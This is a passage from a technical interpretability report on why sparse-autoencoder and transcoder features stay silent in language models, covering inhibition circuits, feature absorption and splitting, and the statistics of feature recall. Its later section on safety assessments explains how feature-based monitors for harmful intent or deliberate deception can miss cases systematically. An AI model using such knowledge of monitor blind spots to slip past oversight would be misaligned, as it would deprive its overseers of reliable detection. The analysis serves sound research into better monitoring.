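just before the model's first word, and divided it among the attention heads and MLP layers. On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components that favour answering tended to act early, and components that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the margin.

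This again looks like answering by default, with a late correction. But an MLP layer contains many features, so a default refusal feature could be active even if the layer's total output favours answering. Nguyen and colleagues also classify components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, rather than by the direction they push. Neither they nor Kazei tested whether known-entity features switch off "can't answer" features, so their results don't show whether newer models contain Haiku's circuit.

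### Gates on reporting an injected concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another default in the open model Gemma3-27B that inhibition can weaken. The researchers added a steering vector, a direction that represents a concept such as bread, to the model's residual stream. They told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought. When they added the vector at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials. It never reported one when they injected nothing.

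To find out what produces the answer "No", the researchers scored each transcoder feature in the later layers by

score = a × d · (u_Yes − u_No),

where a is the feature's activation, d is its decoder vector, and u is the direction that raises the logit of the given word. The 200 features with the most negative scores became candidate "gates". Many of them respond to negative replies or to the text just before one. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, is most active when nothing has been injected. Its activation falls as the injection gets stronger, and this happens whether the researchers add the steering vector or subtract it.

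In the main test, the researchers reset the gates during an injected run to the values they have without injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. (The paper calls this ablation, although it turns the gates up.) When the researchers copied the weakened gate values into runs without injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had no meaningful effect in either test. The model's "Yes" therefore depends on weakening the features that promote "No", and a search limited to features that promote the given answer would have missed the cause.

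The features that weaken the gates are harder to identify. Hundreds of thousands of features, called "evidence carriers", become more active as the injection gets stronger and have decoders that point against a gate's encoder. Some are specific to one concept and others are general. At the usual injection strength, the top gate had an activation of roughly 1,700–2,300. Ablating all its evidence carriers raised this to about 3,800–5,950, while ablating features with only weak connections to the gate left it near its original value. The same happened for "monuments", a concept that the model never detected.

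The evidence for the gates is fairly strong, since the intervention works in both directions on 100 randomly chosen concepts and the "Yes" features provide a useful control. The evidence for the rest of the pathway is weaker. Ablating the top-ranked carriers lowered detection only modestly, so the carriers may matter only in large numbers. The top gate's activation also correlates with detection at only −0.23, so knowing how far this gate has weakened would help little in predicting the answer.

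The gate's activation never reaches zero in these examples, so it is not a silent feature in the sense used here, although a drop in its activation has the same kind of effect. If we only looked for features that are active on one prompt and exactly zero on another, we would overlook it.

Post-training seems to create most of this mechanism. In the base version of Gemma3-27B, the top gate's activation falls much less as injection strength moves away from zero in either direction. Removing the direction that the model uses to refuse harmful requests does not eliminate the pattern, so the gate is not just part of ordinary refusal.

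### Neurons that respond to something missing

Haiku's "can't answer" features and Gemma's gates are most active when something is missing, namely a familiar name or a disturbance in the residual stream. These are language-model examples of what Hesse and colleagues call an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron z encodes the absence of a concept c, in the context of an input x, if adding c lowers its activation:

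z(x with c) < z(x without c).

Like the "no green pixel" node described earlier, a neuron can detect the absence of a concept c if it has a source of positive input and a negative weight from a unit that detects c. If the positive input comes from another concept p, the neuron responds to "p and not c". In Haiku, the positive input comes from the dialogue format and the negative weights come from the known-entity features.

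The definition covers any fall in activation, even if the neuron stays active and the fall doesn't affect the output. Most neurons with a negative weight would probably meet it for some concept. The strength of the inhibition and whether the network uses it matter more.

Standard explanation methods tend to miss encoded absences. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input raised or lowered a chosen output, and researchers normally apply it to an image and the class the network assigns to that image. Suppose a network identifies Irish setters partly by the absence of a spaniel's snout. A picture of a setter has no such snout, so no region can receive a negative score for containing one.

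Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. A spaniel's snout should get a negative score. Attributions can be noisy, so a negative score does not prove that the network encodes an absence. Running the method on many classes also takes a lot of computation.

Their other method searches for the input that minimises a neuron's pre-activation, whereas the usual way to visualise a neuron is to find the inputs that activate it most. They tested both methods on a small hand-built network modelled on a motion detector in the fruit fly, with one output that responds to rightward motion only when leftward motion is absent. The usual methods highlighted only the rightward motion, but non-target attribution and minimisation both identified leftward motion as the inhibitor.

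Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in ordinary image classifiers. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier, they collected the 100 images that activate it most. They then pasted a small 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation again.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
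|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patch shows how much the activation falls when anything is pasted into the picture. In VGG19, it lowers the activation by 10%, while the least activating patch lowers it by 68%. The difference is similarly large in ResNet-50 and smaller in ViT-B/16, a transformer. We would expect some fall from the least activating patches, since the researchers chose them for their low values. The more informative result is that a patch in the corner can cancel most of the activation, even on the images that excite the neuron most. The test does not show whether the network's classification changed, or how often such patterns occur in ordinary pictures.

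Hesse and colleagues also compared their patches with an earlier method that describes neurons by logical formulas containing "not". Patches that matched the "not" part of a formula lowered the activation hardly more than random patches did, from 2.53 to 2.51 in VGG19. A neuron may be inactive whenever dogs are in the picture because nothing about dogs excites it, and a formula fitted to its activations cannot distinguish this from inhibition.

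### Do the inhibiting patterns mean anything?

Hesse and colleagues found that ResNet-50 channels important for one class often respond negatively to closely related classes. For instance, one channel responds to border collies, and its least activating patches show Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would make sense for a classifier that has to separate similar breeds. However, the published evidence for this pattern is three illustrated channels and a qualitative description of the rest.

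Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, are more sceptical of minimisation. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, the images that most inhibit a feature look like the reverse of those that excite it, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In later layers, the two sets seem unrelated. In an experiment, people learned to predict the inhibiting images from the exciting ones for the first layer but not for later layers.

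Hamblin and colleagues also question whether very negative pre-activations serve a purpose. The network turns all negative values into zero, so pushing a feature from −1 to −10 doesn't change its output. We may therefore learn little about the purpose of the negative weights from an image at −10. Hamblin and colleagues propose looking at images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time, which they call maximally tense. Their example is a banana feature that needs negative weights to keep it from firing on a duck's yellow bill.

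To find such images, they split a feature's input into the sum of positive contributions from an earlier layer (drive) and the sum of negative ones (inhibition). They then select images for which both sums are large and the total is just below zero. This comes much closer to finding suppressed features than minimisation does, because the feature would fire on these images without the inhibition.

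But large contributions of both signs can also arise from interference between unrelated features. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must use overlapping directions for them, so an unrelated feature can slightly excite the target. Negative weights may serve only to cancel this interference. The contributions would look the same as on a tense image, even though nothing in the image is related to the target. Hamblin and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and it applies equally to the negative edges of an attribution graph.

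### A shortcut based on a missing patch

Hesse and colleagues show that overlooking an encoded absence can have practical consequences. In one dataset of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a network can learn to rely on the patch rather than the lesion. The researchers exaggerated this pattern in a version of the dataset where every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did.

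The usual remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the patch area contributes to the output "benign". This stops the network from using a patch as evidence for "benign", but the network can still use a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised the patch area's contribution to "malignant" on the benign images. They then tested the networks with the bias inverted, so that only malignant lesions had patches. The last column gives the accuracy on malignant lesions without patches, for comparison.

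| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch | Average | Malignant, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Presence only | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Presence and absence | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Correcting for absence raises the average from 0.41 to 0.59, and most of the gain comes from malignant lesions with a patch. On images without patches, the network reaches an average of 0.81, the same as one trained on unbiased data. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method largely removes the bias.

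The inverted test suggests that much of the bias remains. The average of 0.59 is not much better than the 0.5 that random guessing between two classes would give. Adding a patch to a malignant lesion still lowers accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43, a loss of 45 percentage points, compared with 71 points when the correction covers presence only. The experiment is convincing evidence that networks can use a missing patch as a shortcut, but weaker evidence that this method fixes the problem.

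Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work and suggest that non-target attribution might reveal which concepts inhibit a next-token prediction. Lindsey and colleagues had already done something similar in Haiku. They found the known-entity features by computing attributions for the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt, where the "can't answer" features are off.

### When another token takes the attention

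Inhibition can also act through attention, without a large negative contribution to the inhibited feature. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention head's output and tried to describe every resulting feature with simple rules about the text.

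Most of their rules describe a pair of tokens. For example, one feature fires when "com" follows an earlier "://", as in a web address. The head at "com" attends to "://" and copies over information that activates the output feature. An absence rule adds an exception. If a distracting token, in this case "twitter", also appears in the text, it draws the head's attention away, and the output feature weakens or doesn't fire.

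Friedman and colleagues use the weights to show how the distraction works in this example. They compute two scores: an attention score, which measures how strongly "com" attends to another token, and a value score, which measures how much that token then contributes to the output feature.

| Earlier token | Attention score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | +0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

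"Twitter" receives more attention than "://" but contributes almost nothing, because its value score is negative and 17 times smaller in magnitude. The output feature mainly loses the positive contribution from "://". This is another failure of transport, and the network's weights cause it whenever the distracting token is present.

Reading the texts that activate the feature most would not reveal the exception either. Those texts would suggest that the feature fires at the end of web addresses, but not that addresses containing "twitter" are different.

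To estimate how common absence rules are, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair of input features for each output feature. They checked whether any other input feature had a higher attention score and a negative value score. Most output features had such a distractor, and distractors were more common in later layers. For the first layer, the paper gives the share of output features with a distractor as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another.

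These figures probably overstate how much absence rules matter. The dictionary contains 24,576 input features, and a value score just below zero is enough to meet the condition, so it isn't surprising that at least one feature does. In actual text, only 5–25% of the examples containing the right pair of tokens also contained the distractor. Output activations were lower on average in those examples, but because the examples are natural text, the difference could have other causes.

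Friedman and colleagues also tested the effect of distractors directly in the first layer. They took texts that activate an output feature and added the distracting word at the beginning, one to four times. The average activation fell further with each added copy. This confirms that distractors weaken the features, although the average does not show how many features went silent. The later layers, where the weights suggest that distractors are most common, have not been tested this way.

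### Components that lower an output or a competing concept

Some parts of a network make an output less likely by being active, as the suppression neurons in GPT-2 do. Attention heads can do this too. Copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 Small, described in 2023, lower the logit of a token when earlier layers already favour it and it has appeared before in the text. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a related effect in attention layers in the middle of the network, which weakly push down words related to the negated answer, such as "European" when the prompt rules out Europe. This was visible in over 30% of the examples, less often than the opposite effect, in which attention promotes the negated concept.

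Components like these are relevant to silence when they suppress another feature. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) report an example from FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. They trained transcoders for part of the model and computed attribution graphs for the pre-activation of a chosen feature.

In the graph for a cat feature, they found a feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative edges. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they wrote prompts for 12 scenes, generated three pictures for each, and had people label the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them. Each intervention multiplied the chosen features' activations by a negative number, which reverses their effect.

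| Intervention on prompts with a dog | Pictures with a cat |
|---|---|
| Suppressor × −60 | 0 of 36 |
| Dog features × −60 | 1 of 36 |
| Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | 13 of 36 |

Reversing only the dog features removed the dog from 29 pictures but almost never produced a cat. Reversing the suppressor as well turned the dog into a cat in about a third of the pictures. Mazur and colleagues take this as evidence that changing one concept into another requires acting on both the present concept and whatever suppresses the alternative.

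They also note that the combined intervention used a different strength for the dog features, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the suppressor. The negative multipliers are another problem, because multiplying the suppressor by −30 turns its negative edges into positive ones thirty times as strong. This drives the cat features instead of only removing their suppression. To find out whether the cat features were suppressed or undriven, one would have to set the suppressor to zero and see whether they fire.

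## When the silence comes from the measuring tool

Researchers train a feature dictionary separately from the model, so a feature can stay at zero even when the model represents the concept. The fault then lies in the dictionary or in how we read it, and it would be a mistake to look for inhibition or missing drive inside the model.

### Probes as a check

The most common check is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a concept is present. A probe computes a weighted sum of the activity, as a feature's encoder does, but researchers train it on labelled examples of one concept, whereas they train a dictionary to reconstruct all the activity with a few active features. If the probe detects the concept where the feature is silent, the information was probably there and the feature missed it.

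Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared linear probes with probes that used sparse-autoencoder features on Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect harmful intent in prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training examples. Linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect. A probe that used a single sparse-autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks.

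This doesn't prove that the dictionary missed a "harmful intent" concept. Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no such single concept and that the probe may combine many others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that a probe can also work on the combinations of concepts in its training data and fail on new combinations, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information it detects.

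### Absorption

Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another. A dictionary could represent a pig with two active features, "pig" and "mammal". But the training objective penalises active features, so it favours a "pig" feature that covers both concepts while the "mammal" feature stays silent. The "mammal" feature then represents mammals except pigs. Chanin and colleagues described the problem in 2024, and Ameisen and colleagues give a feature for U.S. cities other than New York and Los Angeles as an example of what it produces.

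This is easy to mistake for inhibition. Suppose the model represents "mammal" by a direction p and "pig" by a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. A cow gives the activity p and a pig gives p + c. A "pig" feature with the decoder p + c reconstructs a pig perfectly on its own. The "mammal" feature can stay silent on pigs if its encoder is p − c, which gives a pre-activation of 1 for a cow and 0 for a pig. If separate upstream features supply p and c, they contribute +1 and −1 to the "mammal" feature on a pig. With a threshold of 0.5, this feature meets our definition of a suppressed feature, although the model represents "mammal" equally strongly for both animals and a probe along p would give 1 for each.

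Later parts of the model also lose nothing, since the "pig" feature's decoder already contains p. If we turned on the "mammal" feature to test the effect of its silence, we would add "mammal" a second time.

The standard test for absorption uses first letters, because it is easy to tell which words begin with S. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes a feature that might fire on 95% of tokens that begin with S and inexplicably miss the other 5%. Researchers train a probe to detect the letter and find the main features that respond to it. They look for tokens on which the probe is right but the main features are silent, and check whether another feature supplies the missing information. If the main feature covers 70% of the cases and other features cover the rest, the absorption score is 30%, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains it.

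*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the absorption test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2. It counts full absorption only if the main features are essentially at zero and one other feature explains at least 40% of the activity along the probe's direction. That feature's decoder must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value, so this last condition excludes very little and the test depends mostly on the 40% requirement.

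The 2024 version of the test used ablation to identify the absorbing feature. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), measuring each feature's contribution to the probe direction gives more consistent results across layers than ablation does. *SAEBench* also counts partial absorption, where the main feature still fires but too weakly, and cases where several features share the absorbed concept. Its results suggest that dictionaries with fewer active features per token have more absorption, as we would expect if the pressure for sparsity causes it.

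### One concept spread over many features

Absorption leaves a general feature that fails to fire on some of its cases, but feature splitting may leave no general feature at all. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the replacement of a broad feature by narrower ones that hardly overlap and together cover the same cases. For instance, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a feature for punctuation marks could split into features for commas, full stops and question marks. A larger dictionary has room for these narrow features, which can describe each case more precisely while still using only one active feature.

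Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with this word, but no feature fired on all twelve. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

Splitting can mislead someone who compares two prompts. One "say during" feature may fire on the first prompt and stay silent on the second, where another feature does the same job. Before we call the first feature missing, we should look for features that fire only on the second prompt and promote the same word. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand and treat the group as one node. The group is silent only if all its members are, so its silence is a much better sign that the concept is absent. But grouping takes a lot of work and depends on finding all the members.

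### Concepts missing from the dictionary

The dictionary may also have no feature for the concept, or only one that captures it badly. The information then ends up in the error term, and the feature we expected does not fire. An extreme case was the earlier request with scrambled spelling, which produced almost nothing but error nodes.

It is hard to say how common such gaps are, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic data with known features. Its sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. How well this figure applies to a real model depends on how closely the synthetic data resemble that model's activity.

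To test whether the dictionary has missed information, we can apply a probe to the model's full activity and to the dictionary's reconstruction of it. If the probe works only on the full activity, the dictionary has lost the information. Smith and colleagues trained probes on both, and those trained on the reconstruction were significantly worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. Training the dictionary more on chat data closed only about half the gap between probes that used its features and ordinary linear probes.

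Another option is to use the model's own MLP neurons instead of a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to trace how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly, so neuron-based explanations can be about as compact as those based on sparse autoencoders. Neurons also have no reconstruction error and can't absorb each other. However, they are rarely exactly zero, so we would have to ask how their activity differs from their activity on a comparison prompt, rather than whether they are silent.

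### Labels that are too broad

Sometimes the dictionary works as intended and only our description of the feature is wrong. Researchers usually label a feature by reading texts that activate it, and these texts may not show how specific it is. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one of Haiku's arithmetic features responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Under the wrong label, its silence on 7 + 8 would look like a failure.

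The same thing can happen with features relevant to safety. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) describes a refusal-related feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Its activation is 47.9 when a user expresses dislike of French people, but 0 when a user asks how to build a bomb. The feature detects unethical content based on stereotypes, and a different feature responds to requests for harmful instructions. Anyone who had labelled the first feature "unethical requests" might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't detected anything wrong with the bomb request.

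To catch a bad label, we can write new texts that fit it, vary them in one respect at a time, and see where the feature stops firing. If the feature misses a whole category of these texts, we should first try a narrower label.

### Firing at another token

A language model often can't identify the topic of a request until it has processed most of it, so the relevant feature may fire on a later token than the word we are checking. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the features specific to the chat model fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Someone who checked only the word "bomb" in the user's message could miss such a feature.

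One remedy is to take the feature's highest activation over the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues found that this generally worked best for detecting harmful intent, although reading only the marker at the end of the user's message worked about as well. But checking more tokens also makes a false positive more likely. If the feature fires falsely on 1% of tokens, and these errors are independent, it will fire at least once in about 63% of hundred-token prompts that lack the concept.

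A feature may fire early in the prompt but stay silent at a later position where the model needs the information. The concept is then present in the prompt's activity, but the model may have failed to move it there.

### Near misses and competition

A concept can be present too weakly for its feature to fire. Suppose a concept has strength s along a decoder direction of length 1, and the training objective charges λ for each unit of activation. For a single feature, the best activation a minimises

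(s − a)² + λa,

which gives a = s − λ/2 if s is greater than λ/2, and zero otherwise. The penalty therefore makes every activation too low and silences weak ones altogether.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in a toy model by keeping the same features active and adjusting their activations to reconstruct the data as well as possible. The activations rose by an average of 22.5% in a dictionary trained with this kind of penalty, but hardly changed in a TopK dictionary, which has no such penalty.

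The pre-activation shows whether a feature narrowly missed its threshold. A near miss isn't enough to show that the concept was present, because unrelated features can also raise the pre-activation. We also need to know how often the pre-activation comes this close to the threshold on prompts without the concept. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) tests probes that take pre-activations as inputs, which keeps the information that the threshold discards.

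In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also go silent because other features were stronger. To check for this, we can look at the feature's rank or run the dictionary again with a larger K. In BatchTopK dictionaries, features compete across a whole batch of inputs during training, but the dictionary uses a fixed threshold afterwards, so a feature's silence no longer depends on its competitors.

Bal found one feature so close to the cut-off that it fired on one operating system but not on another, because the two versions of the same software rounded numbers slightly differently. Looking for the cause of that silence in the model would make little sense.

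### Two opposite concepts in one direction

Bal was mainly interested in features that seem to match a concept but never fire when it is present. His toy model compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions, keeping 22 and dropping the other 10. He trained two TopK dictionaries on this model, a good one with K = 4 and a deliberately poor one with K = 13. For each of the 22 kept features, he found the dictionary feature with the most similar decoder, ignoring the sign. He then presented 500 inputs that contained only that known feature, and called the matching dictionary feature causally inert if it never fired.

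In the poor dictionary, 17 of all 22 matches (77%) were inert, but only one of those 17 passed a similarity of 0.90. The abstract is therefore misleading when it reports that up to 77% of the features passing 0.90 were inert. Bal retrained the dictionaries with a more reproducible procedure and obtained the following results.

| | Good dictionary | Poor dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with a similarity of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
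| Inert among these | 2 | 3 |

The five inert cases have the same cause. When two features rarely occur together, a model with too few dimensions can store them in opposite directions along one line. Known features 1 and 8, for example, have a cosine of −0.9998. The good dictionary has a single feature for this line. It fires on every input with feature 1, but feature 8 makes its pre-activation negative, so it stays silent. A better dictionary would not solve this, because it would only match the shared line more closely.

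Although these dictionary features never fire for the second concept, they can still produce it. When Bal set the dictionary feature in this example to a negative value, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. In the other four cases, the ratio was between 143 and 261. This required negative values, which the encoder never produces. Setting the feature to a positive value, the usual way to turn on a silent feature, would have produced the opposite concept.

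If the feature's pre-activation is strongly negative whenever the concept is present, the measuring tool may be causing the silence. We could also check whether a probe for the concept points opposite to the feature's decoder direction. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes a more direct solution, a dictionary whose features can have positive or negative activations.

The evidence is limited. The five cases cover only three pairs of known features, since two of the pairs appear in both dictionaries, and all five come from one small synthetic model. Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts. Only seven had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. But he recorded activity only at the last token of each prompt, so that feature may have fired earlier.

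### Features that seem missing from a whole model

A similar error can occur when researchers compare two models using a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both at once. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. If the decoder vector for one model shrinks to zero, researchers may wrongly conclude that this model lacks the concept.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that this conclusion was often wrong. The usual training objective penalises the length of the decoder vectors. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base decoder vector to zero, leaving the concept in the error term. Alternatively, other features may represent the concept in the base model. These faults resemble the dictionary gaps and splitting described above.

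To detect them, Minder and colleagues take a feature that supposedly exists only in the chat model and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activity. They do the same for the chat model and calculate

ν = β(base) / β(chat).

A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Repeating the calculation on the error and on the reconstruction shows which of the two faults occurred.

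By this test, most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model were not. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK largely avoided the problem. The researchers then added features to the base model's activity and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half of the features that seemed most specific to the chat model removed 50% of the difference in output near the start of a reply, while adding the other half removed 6%. Ranking the older crosscoder's features by decoder length didn't identify the more important ones.

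Even the better crosscoder left out much of the chat model's activity. Over whole replies, the part it failed to reconstruct restored the chat model's behaviour slightly better than the part it reconstructed. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different situations.

### How often features miss

To interpret a silence, we need to know the feature's recall, which is how often it fires when the concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated something close to this for many features. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

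The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 0.85 to 0.87 for dictionaries with 1 million features. Even some features that seem easy to understand did far worse. Of 1,347 highly interpretable features in one large dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

Tian and colleagues tested whether features had stayed silent because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. They showed people 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature, without telling them which texts had failed. People judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. The features therefore seem to have missed suitable texts.

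The true recall is probably lower than these averages. In the largest dictionaries, the researchers excluded 79% of the features because they fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The new texts also imitate texts on which the feature already fires, so the test can't show that a label is too broad. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the instructions, the new texts activated the features less often.

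These figures also do not separate faults of the dictionary from faults of the model, because a text may contain a concept that the model itself overlooked. A probe can help if we measure recall only on cases where the probe finds the concept in the model's activity.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Suppose a concept is present in 10% of prompts, and its feature fires on 70% of those prompts and 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 contain the concept, and the feature is silent on 30 of them. It is also silent on 891 of the other 900. So 30 of the 921 prompts where the feature is silent contain the concept, and silence lowers the probability that the concept is present from 10% to about 3.3%.

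Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If p is the probability before we look at the feature, r its recall and f its rate of false firing, then

P(concept | silent) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Silence is much weaker evidence than firing in this example. It divides the odds that the concept is present by 3.3, while firing multiplies them by 70.

The starting probability matters a lot, particularly in this report, because we expect a feature to fire only when we think its concept is probably present. The table gives the probability that the concept is present after the feature stays silent, still assuming that the feature fires on 1% of prompts without the concept.

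| Recall | 10% before | 50% before | 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8.2% | 45% | 88% |
| 0.70 | 3.3% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.86 | 1.5% | 12% | 56% |
| 0.93 | 0.8% | 7% | 39% |

Suppose we were 90% sure a concept was present, but its feature didn't fire. If the feature's recall is 0.86, roughly the average in the largest dictionaries that Tian and colleagues tested, the concept is still more likely present than absent. When a feature is unexpectedly silent, we should therefore often suspect a fault in the feature before one in the model.

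### Silence in safety assessments

The same calculation applies when someone argues that a model had no harmful intent because the relevant feature never fired. If such intent occurs in one of 1,000 conversations and the feature has a recall of 0.70, its silence lowers the probability of harmful intent from 0.1% to 0.03%. The final probability is low mostly because harmful intent was already assumed to be rare.

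Silence over many conversations is less convincing than it seems, because the faults described above don't produce independent misses. If they did, a feature with a 30% chance of missing harmful intent in each conversation would miss it in ten out of ten only about six times in a million. But absorption can remove the same kind of case every time, and a feature with too narrow a meaning will miss every case outside it. Adding more features helps only if they don't all miss the same cases.

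Researchers who treat a feature's silence as evidence of absence therefore need to measure its recall on confirmed examples similar to the cases at issue, such as disguised requests if the model may face those. For behaviour like deliberate deception, confirmed examples may be hard to obtain. Researchers also need to measure recall again whenever developers retrain the dictionary, because the new features may miss different cases. Bal advises against letting any automated action depend directly on whether a feature fires, and would use features only to select cases for closer review.

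## Choosing which silent features to examine

Even a faultless dictionary has too many silent features to examine them all. The public cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has about 2.5 million features. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that the graph for a short factual prompt contains 600 to 5,000 features. Nearly all the others were silent, and many of them would have changed the output if they had fired. We therefore need a reason to choose the few we examine.

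### The gardener and the Queen

Philosophers have the same problem with omissions. If a gardener doesn't water the plants and they die, we say his failure killed them, because they would have lived if he had watered them. They would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but we don't say that she killed them. Something other than the counterfactual must distinguish the gardener from the Queen.

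One answer is that explanations need a contrast. Peter Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that we usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the comparison case. If we ask why these plants died while the plants next door survived, the answer is that their gardener didn't water them and the gardener next door watered his. The Queen's failure to water these plants doesn't explain the difference, because she didn't water the plants next door either.

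On this view, we expect a feature to fire on a prompt because it fires on a comparison prompt. The obvious objection is that somebody has to choose the comparison. If we compared the dead plants with some that the Queen happened to water, the difference would be her failure to water the others. Which features we expect also depends on the comparison. When Haiku named a paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write, we could ask why it answered rather than declined, and we would expect the "can't answer" features to fire. We could also ask why it named this paper rather than one he did write, and we would then expect features for his actual work.

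A second answer appeals to norms. In *Causation by Omission* (2005), Sarah McGrath argued that an omission causes an outcome only if the missing act would have prevented it and was the normal thing to happen. Watering the plants was the gardener's job and not the Queen's, so only his omission caused their deaths. But this makes causation depend on norms. If his employer had cancelled the contract the day before, his absence would no longer have caused the deaths, although the plants, the weather and the lack of water would all have been the same.

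Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, in *Cause and Norm* (2009), avoid some of this difficulty by holding that norms influence which alternatives we consider, though not what would have happened. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery at once. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch it, and people tend to name the other as the cause. Even if people are only saying what was at fault, as a critic could reply, their answer would still be useful to someone who wants to know what to repair.

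For features, this means we expect a feature to fire if it normally does on prompts of this kind. But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and these can conflict. Qwen3-1.7B, which Kazei tested, gave far more wrong answers than refusals. If the model has a "can't answer" feature, that feature may usually be silent on questions the model can't answer, even if its developers didn't want that.

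Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), denied that omissions are causes. She argued that causation relates events and that an omission is not an event, although we may mention it in an explanation. On this view, we would look for the causes of an output only among active features, including any that suppressed others. Calling a silent feature "expected" would describe our interests and nothing in the model.

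A cause can work by removing something that was preventing its effect, as Jonathan Schaffer's example of a gun shows. Pulling the trigger clearly causes the shot, but it does so by removing a catch that was holding back a spring, so the shot depends on the catch's absence. Haiku's known-entity features can similarly promote an answer by removing a refusal.

We can choose which silent features to examine without settling whether a silence is really a cause. But we need to state in advance whether we expect a feature to fire because it fired on one comparison prompt or because it usually fires across many, since each basis leads to a different search method.

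### Contrast pairs

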